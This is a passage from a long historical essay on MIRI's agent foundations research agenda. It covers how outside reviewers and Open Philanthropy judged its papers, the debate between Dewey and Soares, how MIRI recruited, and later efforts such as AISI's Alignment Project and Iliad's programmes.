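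Dai's argument is a good reason to look at problems that few people can see, but it doesn't justify leaving them obscure. People can also neglect a problem because it is unimportant or impossible to solve. If making a problem legible is worth almost as much as solving it, then the agenda and the research guide were some of MIRI's most valuable work, and MIRI should have put more effort into explaining its problems. It is uncertain how well this would have worked. When asked for examples, Dai listed them in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, and afterward felt some hopelessness about ever making all of them clear to the people who mattered.

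MIRI continued to defend work that is hard to justify step by step. In its 2025 appeal for funds, it told donors that it wanted to be free to try many odd things, each with a small chance of success, without making an exhaustive case for each one. Donors who trust the people at MIRI can agree to that, but it is harder for a mathematician who has never met them and is deciding whether to spend a year on one of their problems.

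## How outside researchers judged the agenda

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding whether to fund MIRI. Like newcomers, it found the quality of MIRI's research unusually hard to judge, so it asked a group of experts to read some of it. This was probably the most careful assessment of the agenda by anyone outside MIRI.

### Who reviewed what

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all on highly reliable agent design, the largest part of the agenda. Four were on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hires might produce. It also wanted to avoid older work that might involve Paul Christiano, one of its four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of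 Google and Dario Amodei of OpenAI.

Two advisors read each of the four written papers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought the agenda mattered.

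### What they thought of the mathematics

The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The one clear exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that used HOL, a proof-checking program. Kosoy's unfinished draft got very mixed reviews.

Their paper takes up one known way around the Löbian obstacle, which is to have a system trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar made each system stronger than its successor by using inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. Their program produces theorems stating that if a statement follows from the existence of n such cardinals in a model of HOL's logic, then the statement is true, provided that n + 1 of them exist. Software that assumes n + 1 cardinals can therefore trust a successor that assumes n, which can trust one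 that assumes n − 1, and so on.

The outside reviewer of this paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately (Open Philanthropy, *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda*, 2016). The reviewer called the work an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

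The paper on inductive coherence, Garrabrant's stricter requirement for probabilities that become consistent over time, did worse. One outside reviewer, who was working on the related problem of making good decisions with limited computing power, liked the general area. But the paper's algorithm is extremely slow, and its estimates are only guaranteed to settle eventually. Someone acting on an early estimate would not know how far it was from the final one, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could tell them. The reviewer also saw no reason why a practical reasoner should meet this requirement. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

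Soares answered the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He explained that MIRI was trying to improve on ideal methods that no computer could run, so even an absurdly slow algorithm was progress. His explanation addresses the complaint about speed but not the one about early estimates.

The harshest reviews went to a paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor about predicting the results of long computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. A standard way to combine forecasters is to weight each one by its record, and the paper describes a case in which this fails. In that case, questions come in batches, one flip of a fair coin decides every answer in a batch, and the answers arrive only after the batch is over.

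Suppose the batches contain 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 questions, and a forecaster loses the square of their error on each question. If the third coin makes all 100 answers "yes", a forecaster who always gives "yes" a probability of 1 has lost at most 11 points by the end of that batch, while one who always says 1/2 has lost 27.75. The standard method therefore relies on the overconfident forecaster in the fourth batch, although 1/2 is still the right answer. The paper's algorithm eventually makes the right predictions in cases like this, as long as one of its forecasters always makes the best use of the available evidence.

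One outside reviewer thought that any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought a specialist would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two more to write a correct proof, because the published proof had gaps. Taylor posted clarifications. Soares conceded that the algorithm was easy to come up with and added little to existing knowledge.

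Open Philanthropy's advisors compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would do substantially more. The comparison was harsh for an organisation that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, even though the five results were only a sample of its work. MIRI could reply that the comparison may undervalue its main contribution, finding the right questions and definitions, but the reviewers did not only judge how hard the proofs were. The reviewer of the inductive coherence paper had objected to the definition itself.

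### Whether it would make AI safer

The advisors generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for AI safety. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Advisors did not always consider technically impressive work useful. One advisor thought the HOL paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb instead of proofs. Soares replied that if the rules of thumb approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. Another advisor was also sceptical, but considered the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen.

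The advisor who reviewed the inductive coherence paper pointed out that a system can overlook patterns and still be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. But a system could meet the paper's requirement while assigning certainty to a claim it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The advisor preferred work like double Q-learning. A popular method of training AI systems by reward makes them overestimate their future rewards, and double Q-learning corrects this while also improving performance.

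Soares agreed that this was valuable, but expected machine learning researchers to do such work without MIRI's help. He thought the real disagreement was between him and Christiano, over how hard alignment would be without a principled theory. He also thought basic research was more likely to change what kind of AI people built first. The reviewers could not settle either question by reading the papers.

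### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews, Soares estimated the chances that outside reviewers would consider each paper "good", "meh" or "bad".

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Actual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Learning with delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressed; gaps in the proof |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
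| Reflection in HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressed |

Soares predicted the overall reception correctly but was wrong about which paper would be the exception. He had expected most reviewers not to understand the HOL paper, but its outside reviewer found it "exceptionally well-written". He thought the paper on the "grain of truth" problem, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, was the most likely to impress reviewers, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good review. Open Philanthropy did not include it among the five results it assessed.

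MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research. But it would also have made recruiting harder, because a mathematician deciding whether to join would normally have had less help with the papers than the reviewers did.

In comments he wrote before the reviews, Yudkowsky said that progress in AI safety mostly meant getting clearer about the problems. He thought someone who knew that utility indifference was an unsolved problem was ahead of someone who just joked that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. He expected the methods people eventually used to be so simple at their core that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." When MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, he took it as a sign that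 its researchers were still "flailing around".

Yudkowsky was telling mathematicians that a difficult proof was a sign of confusion. He may have been right about the kind of progress AI safety needed, but mathematicians earn respect by proving things that other people could not. An academic who took his advice could easily have ended up with results that their colleagues dismissed as trivial.

When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticism reasonable. It objected that the papers on inductive coherence and delayed answers had led directly to logical induction, a much more significant result. MIRI thought reviewers had missed the papers' importance either because it had explained them badly or because nobody could have seen their importance from the papers alone. One review partly supports this. The advisor who was unenthusiastic about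 inductive coherence had noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile it with another idea of good reasoning, and could imagine being more excited if MIRI succeeded, which it soon did.

### The $500,000 grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

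One reason was that Open Philanthropy did not fully trust its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he understood the problem better, though it might also be because he had worked on MIRI's research himself.

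Open Philanthropy also made the grant because it expected the money to increase the number of people doing technical safety research, mostly without drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as leading AI companies. It wanted some researchers to approach the subject as pessimistically as MIRI did. It also gave MIRI credit for writing about the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001 and for the time its staff had spent on the review.

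But Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, MIRI added less to the field than the number of people it recruited suggests. Open Philanthropy did not estimate how many researchers MIRI had discouraged.

### Dewey's argument

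Dewey explained his own view in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He accepted much of MIRI's case for theoretical work, but doubted that its research would produce an account of reasoning that applied to real systems. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a working AI. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, was close to what MIRI wanted, but the only benefit Dewey had heard of was that two accomplished researchers found it inspiring.

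Dewey was also influenced by how few AI researchers strongly advocated the work, because he expected good basic science to win over a reasonable number of them even if its style was unfamiliar. These doubts led him to estimate about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build safe AI, assuming little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% because other approaches might make MIRI's unnecessary. He thought the most promising of these was training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

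The lack of advocates also affected how Dewey would spend money. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of AI, and he thought research on MIRI's problems did this much less well than other safety research. This was a serious criticism of an agenda that MIRI had published partly to attract researchers. He still wanted to fund some of the work, because a 10% chance was worth pursuing and few others would pay for it. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

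He considered the possibility that AI researchers were put off by MIRI's writing and its distance from universities. He agreed that this explained some of their indifference, but had several reasons to doubt that it explained most of it:

- The reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had praised the HOL paper. If they had been reacting to MIRI's reputation or style, he would have expected them to be more careless and more dismissive.
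- He had talked with the technical advisors at length and was fairly sure that their views came from their knowledge and research taste. Their opinion was probably his most important piece of evidence.
- AI researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed. Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work, and people at Russell's research centre were publishing on corrigibility.

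Russell's example is the most persuasive because its problems came from the same MIRI agenda. It shows that MIRI's reputation did not stop AI researchers from working on a problem they liked. But learning what people value was already close to machine learning, so they may have chosen it because it suited the methods they knew. That would explain why they ignored logical uncertainty, even if it was important.

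### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's summary of MIRI's reasoning "decent" but wanted to change the claim that even minor mistakes in an advanced AI's design would probably be catastrophic. He worried about early design decisions that seem minor but later make a system extremely hard to align, though he did not expect advanced AI to need flawless code. He compared these decisions to the choice, in the early 1970s, to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Decades later, this was still a major source of security holes. He thought a safety-conscious team was most likely to fail by getting stuck, or by building a system so obviously misaligned that the team would know not to use it.

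He also explained that MIRI worked on logical uncertainty to help people understand systems that reason realistically about the world, not to prevent one particular kind of accident. Any such system has to deal with facts it has not had time to work out, so understanding it requires a theory of how it should do so. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He considered the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents, and he hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be as useful as Bayesian reasoning is in machine learning.

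Dewey found part of Soares's reply confusing because Soares had written that MIRI often focuses on kinds of failure that are easy to foresee, but then chose an example that was not about any particular failure. MIRI responded that it had many predictable failures in mind but expected its research to help with all of them in a general way. This position is coherent but very hard to test. Soares's reply also did not discuss why so few AI researchers advocated the work.

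### What the lack of advocates shows

Dewey himself gave the best counterexample to his argument, MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure that it was a major advance in philosophy, mostly because the few philosophers he knew who had seriously studied it thought so. But it had convinced far fewer professional philosophers than he would have expected if it was that good. He concluded that the work was good and that social factors and poor communication had kept philosophers away.

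He saw why someone might say the same about AI researchers and the rest of the agenda, but he thought there was an important difference. In philosophy, people who had examined the work closely had vouched for it, whereas his technical advisors had not vouched for the rest of the agenda. So his argument depended less on how few advocates there were than on the opinions of people who had read the papers.

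A lack of advocates is stronger evidence that the problems are poor when more people have read the papers carefully. Suppose that a careful reader has a 30% chance of becoming an advocate if the problems are good and a 5% chance if they are poor. If ten people read carefully, none becoming an advocate is about 21 times as likely with poor problems as with good ones (0.95¹⁰ / 0.7¹⁰). If only one person reads carefully, the ratio is about 1.4. The thousands of researchers who never open the papers don't affect either ratio.

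Most AI researchers probably belonged to that last group. One commenter who worked in machine learning thought their response told Dewey very little because MIRI's work was "just not on people's radar". The commenter also thought philosophers would be more receptive to the decision theory because they already knew the subject. As late as 2022, Rice and Manheim wrote in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* that none of the related academic disciplines had "embraced or fully evaluated" the research. MIRI had also deliberately looked for questions that did not suit established fields, and Soares described its best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", so some initial indifference was to be expected.

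The calculation also assumes that the readers judge independently. Another commenter pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they might have shared a blind spot. Someone replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better. The commenter suggested several regular contributors to MIRI's research forum, including Demski and Kosoy. But those two had written some of the papers under review, and people who had chosen to work on MIRI's problems were likely to be biased in the opposite direction.

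Enthusiasm is not good evidence of usefulness either. One early contributor, whose main result MIRI's researchers had used in their work on cooperating programs, commented on *What just happened* that agent foundations was an "extremely fun" field of mathematics and philosophy, but did not think it had much connection to aligning the AI systems that people were developing in 2026. Mathematicians might therefore have joined because they enjoyed the problems, much as unfamiliarity might have put AI researchers off.

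AI researchers' indifference, whatever its cause, was good evidence that the agenda was a poor way to recruit them, but much weaker evidence that the problems were bad. The advisors' reviews were better evidence of the problems' quality, though they came from a few people with similar backgrounds who had read a small selection of papers.

### The $3.75 million grant

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy found a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field who read logical induction carefully and wrote a very positive review of it. It had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

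Open Philanthropy then granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It said it had increased its support sooner than planned mainly because of the review and because it had made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. Its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other safety research.

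The review was important because it came from the kind of person whose support Dewey had found missing. But the reviewer was praising a finished theory, while the agenda had asked people to commit to problems that often had no agreed definition. Someone could like logical induction without believing that the remaining problems would turn out equally well.

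## Whether the agenda itself did the recruiting

MIRI's core research team grew from three people to six in 2015, after the agenda came out. But much else happened around the same time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a widely read book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, had appeared in the summer of 2014. The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in January 2015, less than two weeks after MIRI released the agenda, and then began awarding grants. That summer MIRI ran its most successful fundraiser up to then. Throughout this period, Less Wrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story were bringing in readers, and MIRI's researchers were getting to know people at workshops.

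In its review of the year, MIRI wrote that the response to the book and the conference had fuelled the interest that let it speed up its plans. It did not credit the agenda with any of this.

### What each cause would predict

Each possible cause should have brought in different people at different times. The dates in the table allow for the roughly two years that MIRI's recruits typically took to join after their first workshop.

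| Possible cause | Who should have joined | When |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda | Mathematicians with no earlier link to MIRI | A few in 2015, most in 2016 and 2017 |
| *Superintelligence* | Newcomers from many fields | A few in 2015, most in 2016 and 2017 |
| FLI's conference and grants | Established AI researchers, usually staying at their universities | From mid-2015 |
| The summer fundraiser | People MIRI already wanted to hire | From autumn 2015 |
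| Less Wrong and Yudkowsky's fiction | Long-time readers, many of them young | Steadily, from before 2014 |
| Personal contact | People who had spent weeks with MIRI's researchers | Months or years after they met |

Eight of the ten research fellows hired by July 2017 had attended MIRI's workshops, or run one on its problems, before *Superintelligence* came out, so neither the book nor the agenda can have first drawn them in. The other two, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen, had no known dealings with MIRI before 2015. The book, the agenda and the conference all came within about six months of each other, so the dates cannot show which of them, if any, attracted these two.

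MIRI was also growing before any of these events. It hired Fallenstein and Soares in the spring of 2014, and many people had answered its open call for workshop guests in 2013, when there was no agenda to attract them.

The prediction about FLI's conference and grants holds up well. Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, both professors of computer science, became research advisors to MIRI in 2015, but neither joined its staff. FLI's grants mostly paid people to work on safety at their existing institutions.

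The agenda deserves some credit for what FLI did, though. FLI drew up a long list of possible topics for prospective grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which thanked Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda and the Oxford MIRIx workshop for analysing and expanding on it. One of its headings, "Corrigibility and Domesticity", names two problems from the agenda. FLI later gave MIRI $250,000 to work on the agenda. This is the best evidence that the agenda influenced anyone outside MIRI in its first months, but it is evidence of influence on a funder rather than on recruits.

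FLI also thanked Owain Evans, Victoria Krakovna, János Kramár and Michele Reilly for their help with the list. All four came to MIRI's introductory workshops later that year. They were already thinking about AI safety, so MIRI cannot have introduced them to the subject there.

The fundraiser brought in $632,011, enough to reach the first two of the targets on which MIRI had based its plans for the year. The money cannot explain most of the year's hires, since three of the four had apparently started or signed on before the fundraiser opened. But it could have paid for Garrabrant's job and the offer to Bárász, and it allowed MIRI to start paying its research associates. Of the seven associates whose work MIRI singled out that year, three later became research fellows: Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen. All of them already knew MIRI when it began to pay them.

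The book and the conference may therefore have helped MIRI mainly by attracting donors. MIRI's contributions grew by 28% in 2015, which it attributed to new funders, including FLI and an anonymous donor who gave $219,000.

Less Wrong is a good explanation of who joined, since it led Soares and Garrabrant to MIRI. In 2018, Soares was still advising potential recruits to start with the Sequences, by then a book, and the Harry Potter story. He warned that many people who eventually found MIRI convincing had first thought its outlook weird or silly, and had taken months or years to change their minds. That would explain some of the long delay between meeting MIRI and joining it. Less Wrong doesn't explain why the team doubled in 2015 in particular, because the site had been running for years.

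The hiring record shows how MIRI chose people, but much less about how they first became interested. Personal contact is the explanation that best fits the record, since half of the ten research fellows had attended the April 2013 workshop. But MIRI rarely hired anyone who had not been to a workshop, so almost every recruit would have spent time with its researchers, whatever had first drawn them in.

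Most plausibly, many of the candidates came from Less Wrong, MIRI used workshops to decide which of them to hire, and donors who had noticed the public debate paid for some of the jobs. The agenda gave the 2015 workshops and the summer fellows something organised to study. It may have attracted two of the ten research fellows, but possibly neither of them.

### A second agenda, for machine learning

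In 2016 MIRI published another list of problems, for a different audience. That summer, MIRI (2016) announced that about half of its research would go to a programme led by Jessica Taylor on aligning AI systems broadly similar to existing ones. One of several reasons Soares gave for the programme was that it might encourage machine learning researchers to work on alignment.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes eight topics. One is ambiguity identification, a problem from the 2014 agenda about how a system can notice that its training data do not settle a question. The agenda illustrated this problem with an agent that builds smiling dummies. The later paper uses an old story about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learned to recognise the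 weather, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one.

More photographs of the same kind would not have helped, because the hypotheses "it is a Soviet tank" and "it is sunny" give the same answer for all of them. A method called active learning keeps all the hypotheses that fit the data so far and looks for an example on which they disagree. Here it would select an American tank in sunshine for a person to label, and the label would eliminate the weather hypothesis. If each label eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses, ten labels are enough to choose among a thousand.

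This works only if the right hypothesis is on the list. Most of the theory also assumes that future examples will resemble the training data, which fails if, say, the Soviets learn about the network and start disguising their tanks. Another existing method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. Over a thousand decisions, it would still leave out the right answer about fifty times, and Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee for cases where a single mistake could be a disaster.

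A machine learning researcher could start on this problem with methods they already knew and see where those methods fell short. In that respect, the new agenda was much easier to enter than the old one. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its 2016 grant, it cited the new agenda as a reason to think MIRI's research might improve.

The research itself went badly. Soares had predicted modest progress in 2016 on error tolerance and value specification, which covered most of the new work. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rates progress as "limited" on the first and "weak-to-modest" on the second, while logical uncertainty got the highest rating on the scale. Taylor officially led the programme but spent much of the time on other work, including logical induction.

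Taylor came to think the problems were too hard. She and her colleagues had picked them because they seemed important and might be solvable, but had no strong intuition that solutions existed. It was often unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution. She thought the 2014 agenda was better in this respect, although newcomers complained that it had the same fault. Problems that look familiar to outsiders can evidently still lack a clear standard of success.

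By the end of 2017, all of the paper's four authors but Yudkowsky had left MIRI. The programme had brought in one junior researcher, Ryan Carey, who was already collaborating with MIRI on machine learning when it hired him. All four research fellows who joined in 2017 had earlier worked with MIRI on logic or decision theory.

The programme lasted only about a year, and MIRI's recruits usually took twice as long to join. Machine learning researchers interested in safety could also work at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, where they would have many more colleagues in their own field. The programme's failure to attract staff may therefore have had more to do with MIRI as an employer for these researchers than with the list of problems.

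### Recruiting without publishing

In 2017 MIRI began to do more of its research in private and to hire software engineers, and in 2018 it decided to keep most new results private by default. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. If people came to MIRI because of its published problems, recruiting should have suffered.

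Hiring continued, though more slowly than MIRI wanted. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports three new research staff in 2018, among them Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer. MIRI had aimed for ten by the end of 2019, but by May of that year it thought six to eight was more likely.

MIRI's main recruiting method was AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops it ran with CFAR. The workshops were invite-only, lasted four and a half days, and included an introduction to research at MIRI and elsewhere (MIRI, 2018). Of the participants in the eight workshops held in 2018, one joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and several others went to work for other safety organisations. MIRI thought roughly ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI (2019) told donors that its hires and job trials typically came from these workshops, and it planned ten more workshops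 for 2020.

Soares wanted engineers as good as a very good Google programmer. They did not need a doctorate, a machine learning background or research experience, and they could not have studied the new problems in advance because MIRI had not published them. So MIRI could recruit engineers almost entirely by meeting them.

The experience is weaker evidence about mathematicians. Soares still recommended the 2014 agenda to people who wanted to learn about alignment, and he directed the more mathematical candidates to the summer fellows programme. That programme received over 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. Applications more than tripled even though MIRI had offered mathematicians no new list of problems that year. Most of these people must have applied before MIRI announced its policy in November, so the figures do not show that secrecy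 was harmless.

A lack of money did not hold MIRI back either. It raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, more than three times what it raised in 2015, and spent about $170,000 on nine interns, partly to compete for engineers. Yet it hired one fewer researcher than in 2015. Money seems to have helped most when MIRI already knew people it wanted to hire.

### Two other lists of problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Its six authors, most of them at Google or OpenAI, included all four technical advisors who assessed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy that year. They wrote for machine learning researchers and chose safety problems that people could study through experiments on existing systems.

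One of these was the problem in the tank story. They called it robustness to distributional change, meaning good behaviour when a system is given data unlike the data it was trained on. Taylor and colleagues considered the technical challenge the same as in their own version. In less than two years, researchers had presented one problem as a question about smiling dummies, strong mathematical guarantees, and how existing networks behave on unfamiliar data. A student could start on the last version with a neural network and some photographs, without accepting anything MIRI believed.

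The paper came with no grants, though Open Philanthropy said it was interested in funding such research. Nobody had to apply for anything, so there is no count of how many people took up the problems because of the paper. The paper clearly affected MIRI, which cut back its general outreach to AI researchers and spent the time working more closely with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

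The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, combined a list of problems with funding. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million that later grew to £27 million. The fund's backers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several public research funders.

The Alignment Project's list is arranged by academic discipline, and in *Our priority research areas* AISI advises readers to go straight to their own field. When AISI published the list on Less Wrong, the Alignment Project said it had deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its intended readers were therefore specialists whom that community had mostly not reached.

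In August 2025, Geoffrey Irving of AISI posted in a forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) wrote that AISI wanted more experts in complexity theory, other areas of theory and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety. He offered verification specialists two kinds of work: securing the software that safety depends on, and writing mathematical safety results in a form that a computer can check. MIRI had left verification out of its agenda because the field already had plenty of researchers, which Irving saw as a reason to recruit there.

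When one reader asked, "Why complexity theory?", Irving replied with a link to AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, which explains that many plans for safe AI rely on people or weaker AI systems to supervise more capable ones. Complexity theorists have long studied how a weak checker can verify the claims of a stronger solver. Someone who cannot find the factors of a large number, for example, can easily multiply two proposed factors to check them. AISI wanted theorists to prove when this kind of supervision would work and when it could not. It also suspected that the right formal definitions would make some intractable problems approachable, as the concept of entropy had done for information theory. MIRI had hoped for much the same from its own agenda, but AISI gave each discipline a separate entry point.

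AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields from mathematics to economics. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant, about £450,000, was more than FLI gave MIRI for its entire agenda.

With grants of that size, many people would probably have applied whatever was on the list. The announcement also doesn't give the number of applicants who were new to AI safety, which would be the best measure of whether Irving's approach worked. The funding may not last, either. AISI at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, but that AISI planned other academic grants.

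### Agent foundations after MIRI

MIRI says that by 2021 and 2022 it was giving agent foundations only "smaller-scale support". When it parted with the team in 2024, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, given how quickly AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders had considered refocusing the team, or letting it raise its own money as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

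A commenter who was helping the researchers find a new home wrote that the split had at first seemed a serious mistake. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. The researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so the most likely arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individual projects. Demski still had no funding that August.

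In 2026 the subject has no single centre. Iliad, which describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, comes closest. It announced the third in a series of agent foundations conferences for March 2026, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It planned for about 35 people and five days of talks on subjects including decision theory, logical induction and world-models, all familiar from MIRI's agenda. Iliad encouraged local students to apply even if they doubted they had anything to contribute.

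Iliad also runs the most direct route into the field for a mathematician, a three- or four-week course called the Intensive. It is for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad lists agent foundations among the course's topics, along with learning theory and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Students who do very well can go on to a three-month fellowship with a mentor. Iliad offered its autumn 2026 fellows $6,000 a month for travel and housing.

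Iliad selects applicants by their "estimated mathematical strength", which is close to Muehlhauser's old plan of finding people with mathematical ability and teaching them the rest. But Iliad's students see a broad range of alignment research before they choose a problem, whereas MIRI's workshop guests in 2015 spent three days on one topic from MIRI's list.

PIBBSS, a research organisation, and Iliad offered more experienced researchers a six-week residency in 2026, which PIBBSS hoped would lead participants to start their own research groups. A mathematics laboratory at Cornell puts undergraduates, graduate students and professors in groups of three to six, and mathematics for AI safety is one of its subjects. Students there can try the field without leaving university or living on savings.

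People still seem to join through programmes more often than through lists of problems. *Contributors*, a page of biographies from Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, gives two examples. Alfred Harwood became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in 2024, after a doctorate in physics, and José Pedro Faustino, a student in São Paulo, first heard of AI safety at a camp for Brazilian students. Their stories resemble those of MIRI's earlier recruits, though two biographies are weak evidence.

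### Whether AI that proves theorems changes the need for mathematicians

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Avigad explains that AI can now prove research-level theorems, both in ordinary mathematical prose and in a form a computer can check. Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon, urges mathematicians to consider how this will disrupt their work and to respond.

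One effect is more competition for the people alignment groups want. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), some mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and new companies that specialise in mathematical AI, such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. The recruits Muehlhauser worried about losing to Google would mostly have written software there, but technology companies now want mathematicians for their mathematics.

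How much agent foundations needs mathematicians depends on which part of the work is scarce. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis recalls a theorem of his own that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it. Stating it exactly and proving it were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He adds that research is not always like this. Much of MIRI's agenda was, though, because it required definitions from mathematicians more often than proofs.

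A good theorem prover would still help, because researchers could find out sooner what a proposed definition implies. In May 2015, participants at a workshop thought Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length was wrong but could not find a counterexample. Eisenstat found one afterwards. An AI might have found it that weekend, but someone would still have had to state the conjecture in precise mathematics beforehand and then judge whether the counterexample conflicted with what people mean by "what would have happened".

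AI may learn to formulate problems too, but for now it is best at solving ones that someone has already stated clearly. MIRI once hoped that mathematicians with no interest in AI risk would do that work. Agent foundations now has less use for such recruits than for people who will stay long enough to argue about the definitions.
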